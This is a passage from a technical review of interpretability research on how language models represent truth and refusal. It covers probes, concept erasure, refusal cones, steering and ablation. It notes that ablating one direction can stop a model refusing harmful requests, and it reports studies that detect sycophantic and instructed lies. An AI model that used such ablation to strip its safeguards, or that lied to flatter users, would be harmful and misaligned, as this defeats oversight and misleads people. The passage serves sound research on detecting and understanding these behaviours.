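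An AUROC of 0.51 would pass this test, so the counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The team also used activations from a single layer of each model. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements go from opposed to aligned in later layers, so a probe can fail because the chosen layer is too early. For Llama 2 7B, the team chose the layer from a curve that had a clear peak for only one topic.

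In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple affirmative and negated statements also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or", on exam questions and on trivia. On exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. Wording is unlikely to explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier that used only the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it was 50% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, where the original probes were 96% and 99% accurate.

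Part of the disagreement may arise because the label "false" can mean different things. A model can often recognise a false statement written by a researcher. When the model itself writes a wrong answer, it often has no better one, so a probe has to detect something like uncertainty, which may look different in arithmetic and in biology. Bao and colleagues' trivia test used the model's own answers, and keeping only those that a probe rated as true raised accuracy modestly, from 55% to 64%.

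### Why a general direction can exist when transfer fails

Two probes can be orthogonal and useless on each other's tasks even though a third direction works on both. Suppose an activation has two entries with independent normal noise of variance 1, and let s be +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Trivia questions add 3s to the first entry, and arithmetic questions add 3s to the second. The trivia probe is (1, 0) and the arithmetic probe is (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, and each has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other's task. But the direction (1, 1) has an AUROC above 0.99 on both.

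With seven tasks and seven entries, the sum of the seven directions has an AUROC of about 0.95 on every task, compared with almost 1 for each task's own probe. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, and that adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. They take the performance of the summed weights as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere when added, but seven identical probes would also add up to a direction that works.

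More generally, let δₖ be the mean for true statements of kind k minus the mean for false ones. A direction w places the true mean above the false mean for every kind if w·δₖ is positive for all k. Such a w exists unless the differences can be combined, using nonnegative weights that are not all zero, to give a sum of zero. The simplest exception is two kinds whose differences point in exactly opposite directions. With a handful of kinds and thousands of dimensions, exceptions should be rare.

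A general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because training on one kind of example may not lead the probe to it. Likewise, a probe that succeeds on every kind it was trained on does not show that the model has one shared truth feature. In the toy example, a probe along (1, 1) works on both tasks, although no single entry represents correctness on both.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

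Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer on a wider range of material, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth, half of them true:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** for example, statements about what follows from a set of premises.
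- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."

For a fifth kind, ethical truth, they selected 4,000 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, an existing benchmark.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. The honest controls use the same question and biography, but the user favours the model's original answer.

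For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt instructs the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so true statements count as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some older tests of lying, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. They scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each set as the best single-kind probe for that set.

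The failure on sycophancy is more informative than the failure on expectation-inverted lies, because it is debatable whether a true statement is a lie when the user has asked for dishonesty. With the expectation-inverted labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank almost every pair backwards, so a score near 0.55 suggests that the probes also respond to something else, such as whether the statement fits the request. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them backwards. Negation produced the same pattern, in which a probe trained on labels that flip with context ranks statements backwards elsewhere.

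Probes may transfer among the five kinds partly because of how the team made the data. They created some false statements by adding "not" to true ones, so a probe could use that word as a clue to falsehood. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the other probes also work on the ethical set, which has a different format.

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples of the kinds it was trained on. A harder test leaves one kind out of the training data and tests the probe on it. Cho and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset of misconceptions had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on one they had left out raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, but added at most 0.05 in GPT-2 models. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed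 this kind of test, but they labeled whether a model's own answers were right, while Cho and colleagues supplied both the correct and the incorrect answers.

### Comparing probes by the scores they give

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every axis of the activation space alike. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions in a space of 8,192. Two probes may have very different weights on the remaining directions, but these hardly affect any score because the activations barely vary there. Ying and colleagues therefore reweight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together:

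cos_Σ(a, b) = (a·Σb) / (√(a·Σa) × √(b·Σb))

Suppose the probes are a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −24/26, or −0.92, so they look almost opposed. If the first entry of the activations has variance 100 and the second has variance 0.01, the reweighted cosine is 99.75/100.25, or about 0.995, so the two probes score the data almost identically.

The team plotted each probe's AUROC on every other dataset against the similarity between the two datasets' probes. The reweighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, where transfer gave an AUROC of 0.99. This weakens the argument that low cosines indicate separate kinds of truth, but it doesn't explain away the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

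The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. The quantity a·Σb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the reweighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. If the test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores are a good substitute for the labels, and another probe that correlates with them must separate the labels too. Computing the reweighted cosine also requires a probe trained on the test dataset, so we can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a kind of lie for which we have no labels.

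It still describes the geometry better than the ordinary cosine does. Cho and colleagues' misconception probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of made-up answers, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. They describe the two probes' directions as essentially orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. But a score as low as 0.18 means the misconception probe ranked most answers backwards, which the ordinary cosine doesn't reveal.

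### Two ways to erase a label

To look for directions at different levels of generality, Ying and colleagues removed truth information from the activations and checked what remained. They used two methods. The first is Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier to predict the label, ablates its direction from the activations, and repeats until no classifier can recover the label. Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones because the activations no longer vary along those.

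The second is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which does the whole job at once. It rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction (whitening), removes the component along the difference between the class averages, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, the steps combine into one formula:

x' = x − δ × (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average activation, δ is the difference in means, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and w is the covariance-adjusted probe. LEACE uses the probe to measure how much label information an activation contains, then subtracts the matching amount of the difference in means.

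In the toy data from the beginning, with entries s + u + v and v, the difference in means points along (1, 0) and the probe along (1, −1). LEACE therefore subtracts s + u from the first entry and leaves (v, v). Ablating the difference in means leaves (0, v), which also erases the label but changes the activations more. INLP removes (1, −1) in its first round and (1, 1) in its second, which leaves (0, 0) and erases the noise v along with the label.

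The gap can be large in real models. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT, an older language model, where the label was a word's part of speech, with 18 categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the label, while LEACE removed 17. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that ablating one difference in means removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

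The number of directions INLP removes therefore doesn't show how many separate representations a property has. If a classifier's direction isn't parallel to δ, ablating it leaves part of δ behind, and the next classifier can use that part. LEACE can't be used to count dimensions either, since for a yes/no label it removes at most one direction in the whitened space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

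### General, specific and partly shared directions

Ying and colleagues ran their version of INLP first on all the kinds of truth and lying together, then on subsets of them, and finally on each kind separately. They removed each stage's directions from the activations before starting the next, so every new direction is orthogonal to those from earlier stages. Because the last stage treats each kind separately, the directions it finds for different kinds need not be orthogonal to one another.

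The first stage gave five directions that worked across all the kinds. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later ones remained accurate too. No single direction is therefore "the" general truth direction, since one can remove the best candidate and find another. But the model need not have five general notions of truth, because successive classifiers on the pooled data can each pick up part of the same δ.

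The last stage gave four directions for each kind. Most were accurate on their own kind and close to chance on the others. This is better evidence that truth has several dimensions, because it shows that the vectors δₖ for different kinds are not all parallel. The number of directions depends heavily on when the researchers stopped. The main text describes removing 14 general and partly shared directions before the last stage, while the appendix describes removing 21 or 22.

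Probes for all five kinds of truth initially transferred to one another. To find partly shared directions, the team used LEACE to erase the label for one kind, then trained a new probe on each kind. AUROC on the erased kind fell to chance, as the method is designed to ensure. Each of the other kinds remained almost perfectly readable with its own probe, but these probes now transferred well to some kinds and failed on others.

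The team then fitted a model that divides truth information into portions, each shared by a particular set of kinds. It put the most information in portions shared by three to six kinds, and less in portions shared by all kinds or specific to one. The fit penalises solutions that use many portions, so the exact split is only suggestive.

Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions at every level of generality coexist in the model. This would explain why one study finds a general truth direction and another finds task-specific ones. Their evidence is mostly about reading truth rather than steering, and in their steering experiment most of the specific directions did better than the general one.

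### How chat training changes the picture

Ying and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of several models, using probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth. On sycophantic lies, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The team suggests that chat training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in activation space, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

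The comparison shows a change in geometry, but not that the change causes sycophancy. The result also depends on how the probe is trained, since in two Qwen models the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. The base models' probes never detected sycophancy well, so chat training can't account for the whole separation.

### Knowledge and variety

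Vicidomini proposes that the number of truth dimensions depends on what the model knows and how varied the statements are. He compared the main axis of the differences between paired true and false statements with a linear probe trained on the whole activation. The table shows the AUROC of each on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Statements | Pairs | Main axis | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
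| Obscure facts (CounterFact) | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the CounterFact facts. Vicidomini suggests that truth is concentrated in one direction when the model knows a fact and more spread out when it doesn't. He attributes the large gap on the mixture to its variety, because a single axis has to cover statements with different truth directions.

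The difference between 0.051 and 0.062 is too small to support the first claim, especially with 45 pairs in one row. He repeated the CounterFact comparison on 14 small models, where the gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.150. He reports that within each family, models with more knowledge have smaller gaps. This is true of the two Llama 3.2 models, but in the Gemma and Granite families the model with more knowledge had the larger gap, and the Qwen models follow the trend only loosely.

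The gap is also a problematic measure of dimension because a linear probe scores activations along one direction, just as the main axis does, so the gap compares two single directions. In the toy data from the beginning, correlated noise alone produces a gap of 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.84 for the difference in means and 0.92 for the best probe. The mixture row shows that the main axis is a poor choice for varied material, but a single direction still reached 0.841 there, almost as high as the 0.854 on CounterFact alone. This fits the idea that a usable general direction exists but simple methods miss it.

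### What a dimension of truth can mean

Even on a single dataset, the number of truth directions depends on the method used to count them. Cho and colleagues probed answers to misconception questions in 11 models, and the probes worked best with two to eight directions. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32 because the extra directions added mostly noise, so the best number depends partly on how much labelled data the probe has. When they instead counted directions by swapping them between examples in five of the models, the best number was between one and five.

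K kinds of statement have K difference vectors δₖ, which span at most K dimensions, so affirmative and negated statements together give at most two. Sampling noise alone makes measured vectors differ slightly, so a strict count of dimensions would almost always equal the number of kinds the researcher included. We could instead count the directions that account for most of the length of these vectors, but that number would still depend on which kinds are in the data.

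The claim that truth has d dimensions is more informative if it predicts that the span of d directions found on some kinds of statement will contain the difference vector for every other kind. The subspace spanned by t_G and t_P does well on this test for new topics. Azizian and colleagues ran a stricter version, in which the probe for each task had to be a weighted sum of the probes for the other six, with weights chosen using the new task's labels. This restricted probe still did worse than an unrestricted one, so the six tasks had not supplied all the directions that the seventh needed. However, each probe also adapts to the noise in its own task, so the true overlap may be larger than this test suggests.

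## The same tests applied to refusal and to truth

The counts for refusal and truth come mostly from different methods, so the contrast between them could also come from the methods. Two studies help check this, because each takes an intervention developed for refusal and applies it to truth or to correct answers.

### The cone search applied to truth

Yu and colleagues applied Wollschläger and colleagues' search for refusal cones to truth. They showed each model a short factual statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and told it to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether the statement was accurate. They blocked all other output tokens. The statements came from three datasets, about the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the classes of animals.

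The search looked for directions that would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added, make it answer "No" to true ones when ablated, and barely change its replies to everyday instructions. The team then sampled 64 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. The answer-switching rate is the share of correctly answered statements that the model gets wrong after ablation. The table gives the average rate, in percent, for cones of one to five dimensions.

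| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

All five models are also in the refusal study, and the results are similar. One direction is enough to flip almost every answer, and the larger models have cones of up to five dimensions. So the difference between one dimension for refusal and two for truth disappears when the same method is applied to both.

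The low figures probably result from the search as much as from the models. In Qwen 3B, the rate is 45.1% with two dimensions but 78.9% with four. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, and at least one of them must have an average rate about as high as the whole cone's. The search therefore missed a two-dimensional cone much better than the one it found. The figures just below 100% are averages, so a few directions could still be weak.

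Yu and colleagues also compared the basis vectors of their cones with the difference in means. In Gemma 9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, depending on the size of the cone, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. The team concludes that the other axes encode additional structure that the difference in means misses, but the search procedure almost certainly forced these vectors to be orthogonal to the difference in means. Two random directions in Gemma 9B's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, whereas 10⁻⁹ is zero apart from rounding error.

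The first vector's small cosine is more informative because it implies that the cone's five-dimensional subspace contains only about 5% of the squared length of the difference in means. Yet ablating directions from this cone flips almost every answer. A direction that flips answers can therefore be very different from the one that separates the average true statement from the average false one.

The search did not succeed for every property. The team found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews, and they could not train one for toxicity because they had no working direction from which to generate the training targets.

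### Changing a judgement or changing a word

The three datasets contain no negated statements. The general truth direction t_G and the affirmative truth direction t_A both separate true from false affirmative statements, so the experiment can't show which of them a cone contains. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P would also pass the test.

The task also can't distinguish a judgement about truth from a tendency to say yes. Adding a direction that represented only "answer yes" would produce "Yes" for false statements, and ablating it could produce "No" for true ones. Replies to everyday instructions would hardly change, because few of them begin with either word. The switching rate doesn't rule this out, because the team ablated directions on true statements, and a model that lost all information about truth and answered "No" to everything would score 100%.

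The location of the effect is compatible with this explanation. A single direction worked best between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt. Bürger and colleagues studied the truth plane at layer 12, less than 40% of the way through a 32-layer Llama model. By the later layers, a model may already have turned its judgement of the statement into the answer it is about to give.

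When the team let the models answer with any word, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention, so the directions are not tied to two English tokens. But the directions could still represent the answer "yes" or "no" in any language rather than truth.

Asking the model whether a false statement is false would separate the two explanations. The model should normally answer "Yes". Adding a truth direction should change this to "No", because the model would now treat the statement as true, while adding a "yes" direction should leave the answer unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for refusal. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and found that the refusal direction usually left its judgement unchanged. In an online discussion of that test, they said that the output is mixed when the prompt does not ask for one of two fixed words. The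 steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer, and sometimes gives something like "No". Restricting the answer to two words, as Yu and colleagues did, would hide such differences.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses a different control. It compares how much steering changes the log probability of correct tokens with how much it changes that of random tokens. If steering raises the log probability of correct tokens by 0.5 and that of random tokens by 0.4, only 0.1 is specific to truth, and the rest is a general shift in the model's output.

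### Steering refusal and correctness in the same model

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, intervened on a refusal direction and a correctness direction in one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Refusal here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Kazei did not test whether this refusal direction matches the one for refusing harmful requests.

The study uses a new set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 ask about well-known facts from before the model's training cutoff, 153 ask about obscure facts from the same period, and 488 ask about later events. Without the obscure questions, a probe could predict correctness just by detecting questions about recent events. The model answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all about later events.

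Kazei trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For comparison, he trained classifiers on only the question's text and labels such as its topic and expected difficulty. The probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly was 89.4% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the best of these classifiers. For correctness, the figures were 82.4% and 80.0%, a difference within the noise. The activations therefore add clear information about whether the model will refuse, but little about whether it will be right.

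To steer the model, Kazei added the refusal direction once, to the last prompt token's activation after the final layer. The table shows the results for three groups of 30 questions, sorted by how the model originally responded. The dose is a multiple of the activation's average length, and negative doses push away from refusal.

| Original response | Outcome after steering | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
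|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens with a refusal word | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Is a correct answer | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing towards refusal made almost every wrong answer open with a refusal word, usually the "As" of "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% of the replies were refusals. The others typically began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave a wrong answer. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

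When Kazei also forced the reply to begin with "As" without changing any activations, 37% of the originally wrong answers became refusals. Steering therefore seems to do little more than choose the first word. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues excluded vectors from the last fifth of the layers. Kazei's intervention comes after every layer has run, so its effect is weak evidence about how the model decides to refuse.

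Kazei found refusal directions with the probe, from a single latent of a sparse autoencoder, and by optimising for refusal words. These directions were between 50° and 81° apart, yet they produced nearly the same results because each made the same few opening words more likely. The many effective directions in a refusal cone may likewise all act through one mechanism.

For correctness, Kazei repeated the procedure with a direction from layer 18, where the correctness probe worked best, and found no comparable effect. At the largest dose, 80% to 83% of the correct answers stayed correct and about 17% of the wrong answers became correct, whichever way he pushed. Across all doses, only 10 of the 30 wrong answers became correct, and five of these accounted for most of the changes. In these cases the model had already been close to giving the right answer.

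Kazei attributes the difference to what each behaviour requires. Refusing is "an opening the model can always produce", so one direction can control it. A correct answer requires a specific fact, and adding the same vector to every question can't supply a different fact for each. Consistent with this explanation, Ying and colleagues found that steering along truth directions for particular kinds of statement had a larger effect where the model was already more confident. They conclude that steering reinforces correct knowledge instead of turning wrong answers into right ones.

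The explanation is plausible, but the null result only weakly supports it. Kazei added the refusal direction just before the output and the correctness direction ten layers earlier, so the two tests were not equivalent. Qwen3-1.7B is also a poor model for testing correctness, because its correctness probe barely beats a classifier that sees only the question. On two other sets of questions, the correctness probe beat the best such classifier by 24.9 and 21.3 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points in Qwen. Steering Llama along its correctness direction would be a better test, but Kazei did not try it.

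His explanation also accounts for the near-perfect switching rates in the cone study, because a model can always say "No", just as it can always begin a refusal. The important distinction may therefore be between behaviours with a stock reply, such as refusing or giving a yes/no verdict, and behaviours that need a particular fact.

### Interchangeable directions and distinct variables

A refusal cone and the truth plane both have more than one dimension. Every direction in a refusal cone has the same effect, so the cone's dimension is the number of orthogonal ways to produce that effect. The axes of the truth plane instead carry different information, since t_G tracks whether the statement is true and t_P tracks whether the claim is true with any negation removed.

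The difference is clearest with negative weights, which a cone excludes. In the truth plane, all four combinations of signs are meaningful. For example, a true negated statement such as "Paris is not in Germany" has a positive component along t_G and a negative one along t_P.

A truth plane can look like a cone if the data contain only affirmative statements. In the running example, "Paris is in France" has the activation (1, 1.5) and "Paris is not in Germany" has (1, −1.5). Suppose the model answers "Yes" to an affirmative statement when the sum of its activation's two entries exceeds 2, and to a negated statement when the first entry minus the second exceeds 2. Both sentences score 2.5, so the model answers "Yes" to both.

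For the affirmative sentence, ablating the first entry leaves a sum of 1.5 and ablating the second leaves 1, so the answer becomes "No" in both cases. Ablating any direction between the two axes also changes the answer to "No". Adding any of these directions to a false affirmative statement pushes the answer towards "Yes". A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would therefore report a two-dimensional truth cone.

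Testing negated statements would show that this is a mistake, because adding the second axis pushes the model's answers to them towards "No". The cones that Yu and colleagues found could be mixtures of this kind. One could test this by ablating and adding the same directions on negated versions of the same statements.

### A two-by-two design for refusal

Truth research found its second dimension by crossing truth with polarity. A similar design for refusal would cross harm with refusal. Let h be +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let r be +1 for requests the model refuses and −1 for those it answers. The average activation for each of the four kinds of request is then

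mean activation = m + h·d_H + r·d_R + h·r·d_HR

Here m is the part that depends on neither harm nor refusal, d_H is the harm direction, d_R is the refusal direction, and d_HR is the part that depends on the combination of harm and refusal. As with truth, both the lengths and the directions of these vectors matter.

The usual difference in means compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which gives 2(d_H + d_R). This mixes harm with refusal, just as using only affirmative statements gives the mixture t_G + t_P. Comparing refused harmless requests with answered harmful ones gives 2(d_R − d_H). Adding and subtracting the two differences separates d_R from d_H, just as combining t_A and t_N separates t_G from t_P.

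Zhao and colleagues collected all four kinds of request, but instead of fitting this formula, they studied how the activations cluster and respond to steering. Their harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, so refusal, like truth, involves at least two variables when the data vary both.

The design is harder to carry out for refusal than for truth, because researchers can write false statements but can't choose which requests a model refuses. Harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers are unusual, and probably differ from ordinary requests in other ways. A good study would therefore match the wording across the four kinds of request, and fit the directions on some topics and test them on others. It would then steer along d_H and d_R separately, and measure the refusal rate and the model's judgement of harm each time.

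Son and colleagues have come closest to this design with matched sets of four prompts that cross refusal with its grounds (missing knowledge or safety). If c is the part common to both kinds of refusal and e is the part whose sign depends on the grounds, the knowledge direction is c + e and the safety direction is c − e, just as t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P for truth. If the two refusal directions are equally long, the peak cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between them make e between 0.34 and 0.42 times as long as c. In Vicidomini's model, t_P was about 1.56 times as long as t_G. Refusal and truth therefore still differ under the same treatment. A direction from safety refusals still has the right sign for knowledge refusals, whereas a direction from affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones.

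The size of the difference depends on the layer and the kinds of refusal. Son and colleagues' figures come from the layer where the cosine was highest, which makes e look as short as possible. Truth also becomes more like refusal in later layers, where t_G dominates. The directions for safety refusals and political censorship are nearly orthogonal, which would make the common and specific parts about equally long. But no comparison of refusals has yet shown a clear reversal. The lowest of the 55 cosines that Joad and colleagues measured was −0.06.

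### Where a truth code could come from

The origins of the two representations may explain part of this difference. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict a text better if it tracks whether the text has been reliable so far.

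They tested this idea with a very small model and artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example is "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the last token more accurately. When there are many possible attributes, the saving approaches

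H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per sequence. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

Even at 0.99, the model learned to separate true from false linearly. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, but the linear separation appeared only after about 7,500. In a simplified version that the team could analyse mathematically, the model adds the attribute it memorised for the subject and subtracts the one in the input. These cancel when the attribute is correct, which leaves a shorter vector. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever remains. This makes the next prediction more confident after a correct pair and lets a linear probe separate correct pairs from incorrect ones.

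This mechanism may explain t_P better than t_G. It checks whether the stated attribute matches the remembered one, and Paris matches France in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A later step would have to combine the match with the word "not" to get the truth of the negated statement. This is an extrapolation, since the artificial data contain no negation, but it fits the order in which the two directions become strong in Llama 3.1 8B, where t_P dominates at layer 7 and t_G has overtaken it by layer 16.

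The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is less convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. About 2.1% of the events with a certain label were labelled false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a merger did not take place would count as containing a false event. The clustering may therefore be of denials rather than errors.

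A test on Llama 3 8B supports the hypothesis more directly. The model gave the correct answer to a factual prompt a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the true-minus-false difference in means at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This doesn't conflict with Kazei's explanation, because the model had already learned these facts and the false sentences had only made it less likely to state them.

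If the account is right, models learn a truth variable before any chat training because both of its values, true and false, help them predict text. Refusal depends much more on chat training, which rewards a particular kind of reply, and many directions could make that reply more likely. That would lead to distinct variables for truth and interchangeable directions for refusal. But the team did not study refusal, and they say their mechanism is probably only one of several that could produce a truth code.

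## Removing a direction: what ablation takes away and what it leaves

Ablation should affect refusal and truth differently because the directions in a refusal cone are interchangeable, unlike the two axes of Bürger and colleagues' truth plane. Ablating one well-chosen direction can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. When activations cover both affirmative and negated statements, ablating one direction can remove truth only if true and false statements separate along the same line for both kinds.

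An intervention can suppress a behaviour without deleting information, or the reverse. It suppresses a behaviour when the model stops doing something it normally does. It deletes information when the activations no longer differ between cases they used to distinguish, so neither a probe nor a later layer could tell those cases apart.

### Ablating directions in the truth plane

In the running example, t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 1.5) and t_A = (1, 1.5). The table shows the average activation for each kind of statement before ablation and after ablating each direction, along with the distance between true and false statements of the same polarity.

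| | Before | t_G ablated | t_P ablated | t_A ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | (1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "Paris is in Germany" (false) | (−1, −1.5) | (0, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "Paris is not in Germany" (true) | (1, −1.5) | (0, −1.5) | (1, 0) | (1.38, −0.92) |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | (−1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1.38, 0.92) |
| Distance, affirmative | 3.61 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
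| Distance, negated | 3.61 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.33 |

Ablating t_G, the general truth direction, leaves true and false statements 3.0 apart within each polarity, but in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. The second entry is 1.5 for true affirmative statements and −1.5 for true negated ones. With noise of variance 1 in each entry of the example, a probe trained on affirmative statements still has an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements, but 0.02 on negated ones.

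On a mixture of the two polarities, no linear probe can beat a constant guess, because the average true statement and the average false statement are both at (0, 0). A researcher who ablated t_G and then trained a probe only on mixed data would conclude that truth information was gone, although a probe trained on either polarity alone could still separate true statements from false ones.

Ablating t_P has the opposite effect. True and false statements end up only 2.0 apart, but all the true ones are on the same side. A probe trained on affirmative statements then classifies negated ones with an AUROC of 0.92, so removing a direction can make a probe generalise better.

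A researcher with only affirmative data would ablate t_A. This collapses all affirmative statements to (0, 0), so the erasure looks complete on the data that produced the direction. Negated statements change much less. "Paris is not in Germany" has a component of −0.69 along the unit vector (0.55, 0.83), and removing it leaves (1.38, −0.92). The distance between true and false negated statements falls only from 3.61 to 3.33, about 92% of the original, and the AUROC of a probe for negated statements falls only from 0.995 to 0.991.

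The 92% follows from the angle between the two directions. If the ablated direction has a cosine of k with the true-minus-false difference for some kind of statement, the fraction of that difference left is

√(1 − k²)

In the running example, k is −0.385. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, at which ablating t_A would leave 91% of the separation for negated statements. This percentage depends on the layer, because t_A and t_N become more aligned as the model processes the text. At a layer where their cosine is 0.9, only 44% would remain.

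Ablating t_A and then t_N does not remove everything in the plane either. The second ablation moves the negated statements to ±(0.53, 0.36), because subtracting the component along t_N puts back some of the component along t_A. True and false negated statements are now 1.28 apart. The noise has shrunk by the same factor as the distance, so a probe on these activations would separate true from false as well as it did before the second ablation. Removing the whole plane requires ablating two orthogonal directions that span it, such as t_G and t_P in this example.

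Removing one axis makes truth unreadable when the polarities are pooled, but making it unreadable within each polarity requires removing both. Covering more kinds of statement requires removing more directions, because the ablated subspace must contain the true-minus-false difference for every kind. In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues found that erasing truth for one kind of statement left it almost perfectly readable for the others.

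Even the failure on pooled data after ablating t_G applies only to linear probes. The second entry still encodes whether the un-negated claim is true, and real models also represent polarity along a separate direction. Multiplying the two signals gives the truth of the statement, whatever its polarity. A feed-forward layer is nonlinear, so it could approximate that product. If t_G is ablated at every layer, the layer can't write the result along t_G, but it could use another direction.

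Arditi and colleagues say that ablation "effectively prevents the model from ever representing this direction" in its residual stream. This is accurate, but the model may still be able to represent the property associated with the direction if other parts of its activations encode it.

### Why a change in behaviour doesn't show that information is gone

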